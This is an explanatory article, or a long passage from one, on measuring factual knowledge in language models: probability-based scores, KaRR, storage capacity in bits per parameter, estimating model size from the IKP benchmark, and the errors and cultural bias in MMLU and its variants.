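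KL divergence also doesn't show which answer the model moved towards. A model scores 2.46 whether it moves from Entebbe to Kampala or from Kampala to Entebbe. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaces KL divergence with a score for movement towards a chosen answer. In its simplest form, this is the answer's probability afterwards minus its probability before. With Kampala as the target, the move to Kampala scores +0.85 and the move to Entebbe scores −0.85. Another version gives partial credit for near misses, such as a film rating of 4 when the target is 5. In practice, both this score and the one from 2024 use only the first token of the answer, so they can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

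### Confident errors

Entropy is also low when a model is certain but wrong. *MARTA*, a system described in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), uses entropy to decide whether a model should look something up before answering. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones, but answers that repeated common misconceptions did not, so the system skipped the search in some of the cases that most needed it.

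Low entropy on a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, either. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the instructions and examples in the prompt. Depending on the model and the prompt, 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and accurate. The models gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty.

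Entropy can also overstate a model's uncertainty about a fact. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, warns that a model divides its probability among different spellings of an answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". This raises the entropy even if all the probability is on the same city.

Newer methods catch confident errors by checking whether the answers are correct. *FAITH* (2026) takes six answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. Zero entropy counts as knowledge only if the answers are right. If all six are wrong, the model is classed as lacking the fact, because a model with at least a 50% chance of answering correctly would fail six times in a row less than 2% of the time. *KScope* (2025) applies statistical tests to repeated answers and has separate categories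 for consistent correct knowledge, consistent wrong knowledge and no knowledge.

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) avoid the problem by starting only with questions that the model gets right. They then raise the *temperature*, which evens out the probabilities from which the model samples each word, until fewer than five of ten answers are correct. Their score combines this temperature with the initial entropy and ranges from 0 to 1. Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 0.94 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 0.76. The score measures how firmly a model holds the facts it gets right, not how many facts it knows. Numerical answers tended to be more robust than names of people, perhaps because names are longer and offer more chances for a mistake.

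### KaRR: taking away part of the question

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, never show the model the answer. Their measure, KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio), compares the probability of the correct answer with what it would be if the question lacked its subject or its relation. For the fact that Shakespeare was a playwright, the calculation uses three probabilities of "playwright":

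- p(both), after prompts such as "William Shakespeare worked as a";
- p(subject), after prompts about Shakespeare that don't specify the relation;
- p(relation), after prompts about the occupations of various people.

KaRR = √( p(both)/p(subject) × p(both)/p(relation) )

The logarithm of KaRR is the average amount by which the answer's surprisal falls when the missing piece of the question is supplied. Each probability covers many wordings and names, including "Swan of Avon" for Shakespeare and "dramatist" for playwright, so alternative spellings are also less of a problem.

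A fact counts as known if its KaRR is above 22. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% given both the subject and the relation, 2% given only the subject, and 1% given only the relation. The ratios are 20 and 40, and KaRR is 28, so the fact counts as known. The second ratio guards against guesses at common answers, but it can also reject real knowledge. Suppose a model is certain that an actor's native language is French, but gives French a probability of 5% given only the actor and 30% given only the relation. The ratios are 20 and 3.3, and KaRR is 8. With the relation alone at 30%, a model could pass on this fact only if its probability given only the actor were much lower.

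Dong and colleagues checked KaRR on GPT-2 XL in two ways. First, people wrote about ten prompts for each of 410 facts, and others judged the model's answers. The table shows each method's agreement with these ratings as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Second, the researchers made false facts by replacing the correct answer with one that the template makes likely, and counted how many each method classified as known.

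| Method | Kendall's tau with human ratings | False facts accepted, in % | True facts accepted, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, P@1 | 0.17 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| LAMA, P@10 | 0.08 | 64.3 | 17.0 |
| ParaRel | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Average probability over many prompts | 0.32 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 1.9 | 16.9 |

P@1 accepted false facts as often as true ones, while KaRR accepted true facts almost nine times as often as false ones. KaRR's agreement with the human ratings is the best in the table but still moderate. The false facts were the kind that KaRR should reject most easily, because their answers are likely even when the subject is left out.

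Across 20 models, the share of facts that counted as known ranged from 3.2% for T5-large to 23.1% for OPT-175B. Larger models generally did better within a family. LLaMA, for example, rose from 12.4% with 7 billion parameters to 14.6% with 65 billion. Comparisons between families are harder to trust. The original GPT from 2018, with 0.12 billion parameters, scored 9.6%, ahead of Falcon 7B at 8.0%. Dong and colleagues chose the threshold of 22 so that the share of known facts for GPT-2 XL matched human judgements on a sample of 200, and that threshold may not suit models that distribute their probabilities differently.

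The same doubt applies to chat training. LLaMA 13B scored 13.9%, while Alpaca and Vicuna, which were both further trained from it, scored 8.2% and 19.5%. Dong and colleagues suggest that Vicuna gained knowledge because its training data came from a more knowledgeable model. But as with Gemma 3 on BEAR, the extra training may mainly have changed how the models handle plain sentences.

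## Counting stored knowledge in bits

KaRR and the KL score measure a model's knowledge of one fact at a time. To measure its total knowledge, researchers need a unit for adding up facts that contain different amounts of information, and they usually use the bit.

### The size of a fact

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a university was equally likely to have opened in any of 500 years. Identifying the right year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, because nine questions that each halve the range are just enough to find it. Identifying one of 200 equally likely cities takes about 7.6 bits.

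The 9 bits are the surprisal, measured in bits instead of nats, that a model has for the right year when it has learned nothing about the university. The amount a model has stored is 9 bits minus its surprisal. A model that has narrowed the answer to ten equally likely years still has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, so it has stored about 5.6 bits.

The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how well someone could guess it beforehand. The maker of the Fiat Multipla takes almost no bits because the car's name includes it. Real founding years take fewer bits on average than years drawn evenly from five centuries, because some years are more likely than others. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for real facts, so most researchers measure capacity with invented facts, whose probabilities they set themselves.

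### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up as many as 20 million people and chose each person's details at random.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, shown by the pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
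| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city. A program turned the details into short paragraphs, using 50 sentence patterns for each detail, and the researchers trained models only on these paragraphs.

To find out how much a model had stored, they added up its surprisal on the tokens that state the details. They ignored the other words, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", because predicting those takes no knowledge of the person. Names count too, since the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names (27.3 bits) belong to people in the data. For N people and P parameters, with surprisal in bits, the measure is

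bits per parameter = N × [(47.6 − surprisal of details) + (27.3 − surprisal of name)] / P

The surprisal of the name can't fall to zero, because even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next. With a million people, it is at least 19.9 bits, so a model can learn at most 7.3 bits per name.

For example, suppose a model with 22 million parameters has learned about a million people, and its average surprisal is 9.6 bits for a person's details and 21.3 bits for the name. It has stored 38 bits per person for the details and 6 for the name, or 44 million bits in total, which is 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for random data, a model's parameters must hold at least roughly this much information to make predictions that good.

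Two bits per parameter was also about the limit. The researchers trained models of GPT-2's design, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on each fact 1,000 times. The best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned almost everything when the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. When training included each fact only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

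The design of the network made little difference after 1,000 exposures. Models with the Llama and Mistral designs stored about as much as GPT-2, although they stored up to 1.3 times less after 100 exposures. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, also lost little capacity. A version with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, while using only 8.8% of them for each token. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same test to a newer design.

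The rest of the training data mattered much more. When seven eighths of the training tokens were "junk" and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, it stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, it stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, perhaps because the token marked that text as useful, much as a web address helps a model recognise a reliable site.

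Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. The comparison assumes that these texts, which total about 20 billion words, contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, but the researchers did not measure this density. It also assumes training with 1,000 exposures to every fact and little junk data, so it estimates how much such a model could store rather than how much an ordinary one contains.

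Models cannot always use the knowledge they store. Models that saw a single fixed biography of each person stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models trained this way can hardly answer questions about the people. When the wording of the biographies varied, the models could answer questions after some further training.

### Random sequences

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from *generalisation*, which it defines as learning the patterns behind the data. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have memorised the number or learned to multiply. The paper measures how much further a text can be compressed using the trained model than using a reference model that represents the general patterns, and counts only this additional saving as memorisation.

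To measure capacity, the researchers trained small GPT-type models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can save bits only by memorising them. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. The researchers increased the number of sequences until the total memorised stopped growing. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

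The models stored an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the size of each parameter increased the amount stored by less than 10%. Morris and colleagues' overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter, which they regard as a lower bound because training may not find the best possible parameters.

None of those bits are facts about the world. When the researchers trained models on web pages instead, the amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then fell as the models began to generalise. Under their definition, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" would probably count mostly as generalisation, because a reference model trained on more text would also predict it. So the 3.6 bits are better understood as a limit on storage of any kind than as a measure of factual knowledge.

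### Counting whole facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. They took real facts, such as founding dates and legal representatives, from a table of 10 million companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts for which it could give at least 95% of the answers exactly.

Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the tokens of the vocabulary. With fewer than about 35 passes through the data, the models memorised almost nothing accurately, and capacity levelled off only at around 1,000 passes. The researchers estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, which they put at 15 billion triples, would take 100 passes and a trillion parameters, or about 67 parameters per triple.

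They also found that models store related facts inefficiently. Once a model has stored who runs each company, the list of which company each person runs adds almost no bits of information. Yet learning both directions of the same facts was as hard for the models as learning two unrelated sets. The same was true of facts that follow from others, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. Only closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, were easier to learn together. A count of distinct bits may therefore understate how much capacity a model has used.

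In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues suspected that such inefficiency came from poor training. They looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random triples without error. They tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times.

They found that the necessary *width*, the length of the vector that represents each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts. At that width, there were 4,617 parameters outside the embeddings, fewer than one for every ten facts. The researchers suggest that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates implied.

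That conclusion depends on leaving out the embeddings. Every person or thing in the data had its own token and therefore its own vector, so 99% of the largest model's parameters were in the embedding table. With the embeddings included, the figure for the six largest datasets was between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter and seemed to be levelling off.

In a further test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the embedding table much smaller. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. Across all parameters, the models stored roughly 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96. Storage per parameter was therefore similar, even though the facts had moved from the embeddings to the rest of the network.

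Their results challenge Lu and colleagues' findings on related facts. With careful tuning, datasets that included reversed or derivable facts needed smaller models than random datasets did, at least for sets of 360 or more facts. With only basic tuning, this advantage disappeared. Wasteful storage may therefore result from ordinary training rather than from a fixed property of the networks. However, the evidence comes from tiny models, and large models rarely get such favourable conditions.

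### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the models stored | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies in English | 100 | about 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies in English | 1,000 | 2 to 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, one token per name | up to 40,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | hundreds to many thousands | about 3.6 |

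The gap between 2 and 3.6 may exist because Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences, which their measure does not count. Morris and colleagues also trained for longer, which is another possible explanation. Their models would have gone through a dataset of 36,000 sequences more than 50,000 times.

Both explanations look incomplete, because the models that Basareh and colleagues trained on triples had no sentences to learn and saw each fact many thousands of times, yet stored only about 2 bits per parameter. The requirement of perfect recall may account for some of the gap. A model that must make no errors needs spare capacity, whereas Morris and colleagues overfilled their models and counted every partial saving. Networks may also store long sequences more efficiently than separate facts. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so the cause remains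 uncertain. For facts, as opposed to random text, 2 bits per parameter after thorough training is the better-supported figure.

### Estimating a model's size from its knowledge

If capacity grows with size, it might be possible to estimate a model's size from the knowledge it stores. This would be useful because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried this in 2026 with a benchmark named Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP). Incompressible facts are ones that cannot be worked out from other knowledge, such as the year a small museum opened.

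IKP has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly for the two easiest tiers. Another 557 come from Wikidata, 345 are about the work of individual computer scientists, and Li wrote or collected the remaining 97. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth includes one about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh includes one about which country contains Tadekho Hill.

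Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. They range from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answered it correctly and the third did not. The last tier contains questions that all six got wrong.

Several filters removed unsuitable questions:

- questions with answers that a model could calculate;
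- questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates;
- researchers who share a name with others, and researchers in machine learning, whose work may be unusually common in training data.

To make guessing harder, the questions about researchers ask for a field and also for a paper, system, institution or co-author. A later check found 89 questions that were still ambiguous or wrong, and removing them left 1,311.

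A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. Li compared the scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, with their known sizes and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Model size explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points, so a model with 10 billion parameters should score about 40% and one with 100 billion about 56%.

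The line is consistent with the finding that capacity grows in direct proportion to size. Each landmark is several times larger than the last, so equal steps in difficulty correspond to multiplying the size. The logarithm therefore comes at least partly from how Li built the tiers, and the score cannot be converted into bits.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better than the count used for each token (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models can store facts in all their experts.

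### How precise the estimates are

Estimating a model's size from its score magnifies small errors. Doubling a model's size adds about five points to its score, so an error of five points doubles or halves the estimate. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it runs from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters.

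The interval does not account for scoring choices. In the first version of IKP, each wrong answer subtracted a point. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reproduced its results and found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot on hard questions, and so made the line flatter. As a result, a high score implied a much larger model than it would have otherwise. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers.

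| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Treatment of wrong answers | Trillions of parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Penalty, but no tier score below zero | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29.0 |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | Penalty, negative tier scores allowed | 1.5 | 0.3 to 8.3 |
| Revised version | No penalty | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

Sturb and LawrenceC's corrected line fits the open models less well than the original, and they don't present 1.5 trillion as the true size. They take the difference as evidence that the method is unreliable for individual closed models. Li agreed in a reply to their post and added that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review. The revised version drops the penalty, so the question of negative scores no longer arises.

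### Knowledge has not become cheaper to store

Newer models reason much better than older models of the same size. According to the proposed "densing law", the capability of a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge followed this rule, IKP scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

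This is the best-supported result from IKP. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it on the first version in several ways, such as comparing only models from the same company, and never found a trend close to the predicted one. The data are still consistent with slow progress. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about four points a year, which is slightly less than the gain from doubling a model's size.

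Other benchmarks show the same contrast. For models of a given size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. On SimpleQA they rose by only 0.03 points a month, although that figure comes from ten models.

This is probably because models can reuse a method of reasoning. A model that learns to balance chemical equations can apply the method to thousands of questions, and better training can teach such methods to smaller models. Knowing when one museum opened barely helps a model predict when another did, so it has to store each date separately. The capacity experiments support this explanation, since changes in network design barely raised the limit of 2 bits per parameter.

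A flat trend doesn't prove that models have no room for more facts, however. Developers could probably make a model of the same size do better on IKP by training it more often on pages about small museums and obscure researchers. They may have had no reason to do so, in which case the flat trend partly reflects their priorities.

### What else affects the score

Size estimates based on scores are too low for models that often decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. The scores correspond to about 50 billion parameters for Sonnet 4 and 1.1 trillion for its predecessor, which is hard to believe. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often decline as lower bounds.

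Penalising wrong answers would reduce this problem but change the estimates for other models. With a one-point penalty and no negative tier scores, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 0.5 to 1.2 trillion, and the estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely declines, falls from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion. Thinking added only 2.3 points on average, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size.

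Training data is another source of error. The capacity experiments showed that the same network can store half as much if it sees each fact fewer times, and far less if most of its training text is junk. Using Li's line means assuming that models of all kinds have had broadly similar training. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, with 70 billion parameters, scored like a model with 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion. Li attributes these errors to differences in chat training and refusals, but differences in training text could have similar effects.

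A fact can also be obscure even when its subject is well known. For the most prominent places and institutions in IKP, models got 73% of the questions about names right but only 47% of those about founding years. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. A developer could therefore raise a model's score without making the model larger, by adding more encyclopedias or local histories to the training text.

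The tiers are biased because they depend on what six particular landmark models happened to know. The year of the Battle of Hastings is in the same tier as the founding year of Hunan Normal University, which suggests that one landmark happened to get the Hastings question wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on the sixth tier, largely because its own correct answers define that tier, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the estimates. Four of the other five landmarks are Qwen models, so the order of difficulty may also favor models with similar training data. Leaving a landmark out of the fitted line, as Li did in one check, does not remove this bias, because its answers were still used to sort the questions.

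The method has the least data at the scale of the largest closed models. Only two points on the line are above a trillion parameters, and the largest open model has 1.6 trillion. The estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 therefore assumes that the line continues to almost three times that size. It also assumes that OpenAI's training produces as much factual recall per parameter as the training of open models.

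## Multiple-choice exams: MMLU and its revisions

Companies that release a language model usually publish its exam results, and for several years the main exam was MMLU ("massive multitask language understanding"). Its questions come from school and university subjects instead of a knowledge base, and each has four answer choices.

### How the exam works

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, wanted to test what models learn from their training text across the subjects that people study. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, which US graduate schools use for admission, and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others were written for undergraduate courses or for readers of Oxford University Press books. The questions cover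 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions in each.

Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, based on the scores of the top 5% of human test-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

In the original scoring method, the model receives up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the test question with its lettered options and the word "Answer:". A program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, even if that letter is an unlikely continuation. For example, if a model assigns 5% to C, 2% to each of the other letters and most of the rest to "The", its answer is C.

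Companies often withhold these probabilities, so researchers who test closed models take the answer from generated text. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) instructs such models to reply with the correct option only. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lets the model reason in writing first, then uses a program to search the text for a phrase like "answer is (C)". If the program finds none, it picks an option at random.

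### Facts and calculation in one score

Some MMLU questions require only recalling a fact, such as the number of chromosomes in human body cells. The answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives another example, a question that mainly tests whether a model remembers the definition of *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the argument from ignorance.

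Other questions require no knowledge of the world. In one, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the model has to convert 42 baps into daps. The units are invented, so the model has to calculate that 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps.

Recall questions and calculation questions each earn one point, so a model can raise its score by getting better at arithmetic without learning any new facts. GPT-3 was much better at recall. It could recite the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It scored 69% on US foreign policy, 47.4% on college medicine and 29.9% on elementary mathematics.

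For most of the exam, however, written reasoning helps little. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 87.2% when it answered directly and 88.7% when it reasoned first, while the score of the much smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 66.6% to 62.7%. A strong model may do short calculations without writing them down, but these results suggest that MMLU is mostly a test of knowledge.

### From 44% to above 90%

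| Year | Model | MMLU score, in % |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 26.0 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 43.9 |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | 48.9 |
| 2021 | Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 60.0 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 67.5 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 88.7 |

The figures for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla come from the results table that Hendrycks and colleagues published with the test's code. UnifiedQA, which had further training on other question-answering datasets, beat a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size, so training on the format can also raise a score.

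Progress slowed after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Wang and colleagues observed that most leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 scored above 90%, higher than the 2020 estimate for human experts. By then the exam was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the highest achievable score to be told apart. That limit depends on how many of the questions are faulty.

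### Errors in the questions and the answer key

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. These 5,700 questions make up MMLU-Redux. For each question, the experts decided in turn whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether MMLU's answer key listed that option. They searched for the question's original source and compared the answers, but could overrule the source. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in places such as textbooks and government websites.

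| Type of error | Example or typical cause | Estimated share of MMLU, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | A question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing | 2.47 |
| Several correct answers | Two formulas are logically equivalent, but only one counts as right | 1.54 |
| Wrong answer in the key | The key for a virology question recommends sending the US army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks | 1.42 |
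| No correct answer | Someone cut five options to four and dropped the right one | 0.62 |
| Unclear options | A program split one option into two | 0.44 |
| All errors | | 6.49 |

Virology had the most faulty questions, 57 of the 100 sampled, including 33 with a wrong answer in the key. Logical fallacies had 26, college chemistry 25, professional law 18 and human sexuality 17. Nine subjects had none. Errors in professional law distort the overall score the most, because the subject has 1,534 questions and accounts for about 30% of all the estimated errors. Its questions assume US law but don't specify this, and the right answer can differ between jurisdictions.

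Sampling error alone makes the overall rate uncertain by about one percentage point either way, and annotators sometimes disagreed. Their agreement on the type of error, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.96 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology.

Gema and colleagues also tried to find the errors automatically. Their most sensitive set-up, Claude 3 Opus with retrieved text, detected 84% of the faulty questions but flagged many valid ones.

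The researchers then compared ten models' rankings in the five worst subjects before and after removing the faulty questions. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth place among the ten to a four-way tie for first. The researchers report a rise from 16th place to first, but the 16th place comes from a longer leaderboard. Only 43 virology questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models (93% and 86%) were three questions apart.

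Some of the published score changes on MMLU's human sexuality questions are too large to come from removing 17 questions out of 100. GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%, and one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94%. The two evaluations must also have differed in some other way. The comparison shows that rankings in an error-ridden subject are unreliable, but it gives little reason to think that a corrected exam would change the models' overall ranking.

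### The ceiling and a two-point gap

The effect of an error on a perfectly informed model depends on its type. The model would lose every question with a wrong answer in the key. If no option is correct, a guess would still match the key a quarter of the time, and if two are correct, half the time. Together these errors would cost it about 2.7 points:

1.42 + ¾ × 0.62 + ½ × 1.54 ≈ 2.7

Unclear questions and options make up another 2.9% of the exam. A model would lose no points on them if it always worked out what the question meant, and about 2.2 points if it could only guess. The highest achievable score is therefore about 95% to 97%, or 93.5% if the model was marked wrong on every faulty question. GPT-4o scored 88.7%, which probably left between six and nine points for improvement, rather than the 11.3 that Wang and colleagues calculated.

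A model could exceed this ceiling by memorising the answer key, including its errors. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation because models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the others. But most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several correct answers, so a model can often match the key without having seen it.

Suppose one model scores 88% and another 86% on a test of about 14,000 questions, a gap of about 280 questions. Roughly 910 of the questions are faulty. They could explain the whole gap only if the first model matched the answer key on them 31 percentage points more often than the second. Luck would not produce such a difference, because if both models guessed on every faulty question, the gap would usually change by less than 0.3 percentage points. There would have to be a systematic cause, such as one model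 having memorised the key.

The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, a model's MMLU score typically varied by four to five points, and in one case by 11. A two-point gap between models is therefore meaningful only if both received the same prompt. Even with the same prompt, a two-point gap in a single subject means little. In virology, it corresponds to about three questions, and more than half of the virology questions are faulty.

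### MMLU-Pro: more options and harder questions

Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro to separate the strongest models again. They first gave the original questions to eight small models and discarded the 5,886 that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added problems from a science website and from two collections of university-level problems, TheoremQA and SciBench. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional distractors to raise the number of options from four to ten, which lowers the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 10%. Experts checked the answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged distractors that might be correct for experts to review and remove. The final exam has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, and these removals left 17% of the questions with fewer than ten options.

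GPT-4o had the best original score, 72.6%. Changing the prompt usually moved scores by only about two points. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo grew from about two points on MMLU to about nine, but hardly any of the increase came from subjects that depend on knowledge.

| MMLU-Pro subject | GPT-4o, in % | GPT-4 Turbo, in % | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 disciplines | 72.6 | 63.7 | 8.9 |
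| Engineering | 55.0 | 35.9 | 19.1 |
| Physics | 74.7 | 61.0 | 13.7 |
| Mathematics | 76.1 | 62.8 | 13.3 |
| History | 70.1 | 67.7 | 2.4 |
| Psychology | 79.2 | 78.3 | 0.9 |
| Law | 51.0 | 51.2 | −0.2 |

Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.5 on MMLU. This is partly because MMLU-Pro's filter removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, since small models already knew many of the historical facts. MMLU-Pro is therefore better at distinguishing strong models, but it is a weaker test of factual knowledge than MMLU.

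The expert review removed many faulty questions, but Gema and colleagues found that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro. The new distractors also introduced errors. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check exam questions against 19 rules that educators follow. By this check, 22% of MMLU-Pro's questions had distractors that were also correct, compared with 10% of MMLU's. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the keyed answer is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change".

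The judges agreed only moderately with human annotators, and their 10% for MMLU is far above the 1.5% that Gema and colleagues' experts found, so the increase is more informative than either percentage. Balepur and colleagues also tested ten models of very different strength, including GPT-5 and the older Command R. The models averaged 79% on MMLU, 81% on MMLU-Redux and 63% on MMLU-Pro.

### Global MMLU: translation and cultural bias

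Developers often test models in other languages with machine translations of MMLU. Singh and colleagues tried to improve on this with Global MMLU, which has all of the roughly 14,000 test questions in 42 languages. For 14 languages, they used professional translations or had professionals correct Google Translate's output. Volunteers corrected part of the exam in 11 more, 16 have only machine translation, and the remaining language is the original English. Reviewers changed about 37% of the translations they checked, so an uncorrected exam partly measures the quality of its translation.

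Even a perfect translation leaves the subject matter unchanged. A student in Lagos who takes the exam in Yoruba still has to answer questions about US law and history. To measure this bias, Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each subject and had at least three annotators label each one. They found that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels, and North America and Europe for 84.9% of the regional labels. The annotators judged 68% of the humanities questions culturally sensitive, but very few of those in science and mathematics.

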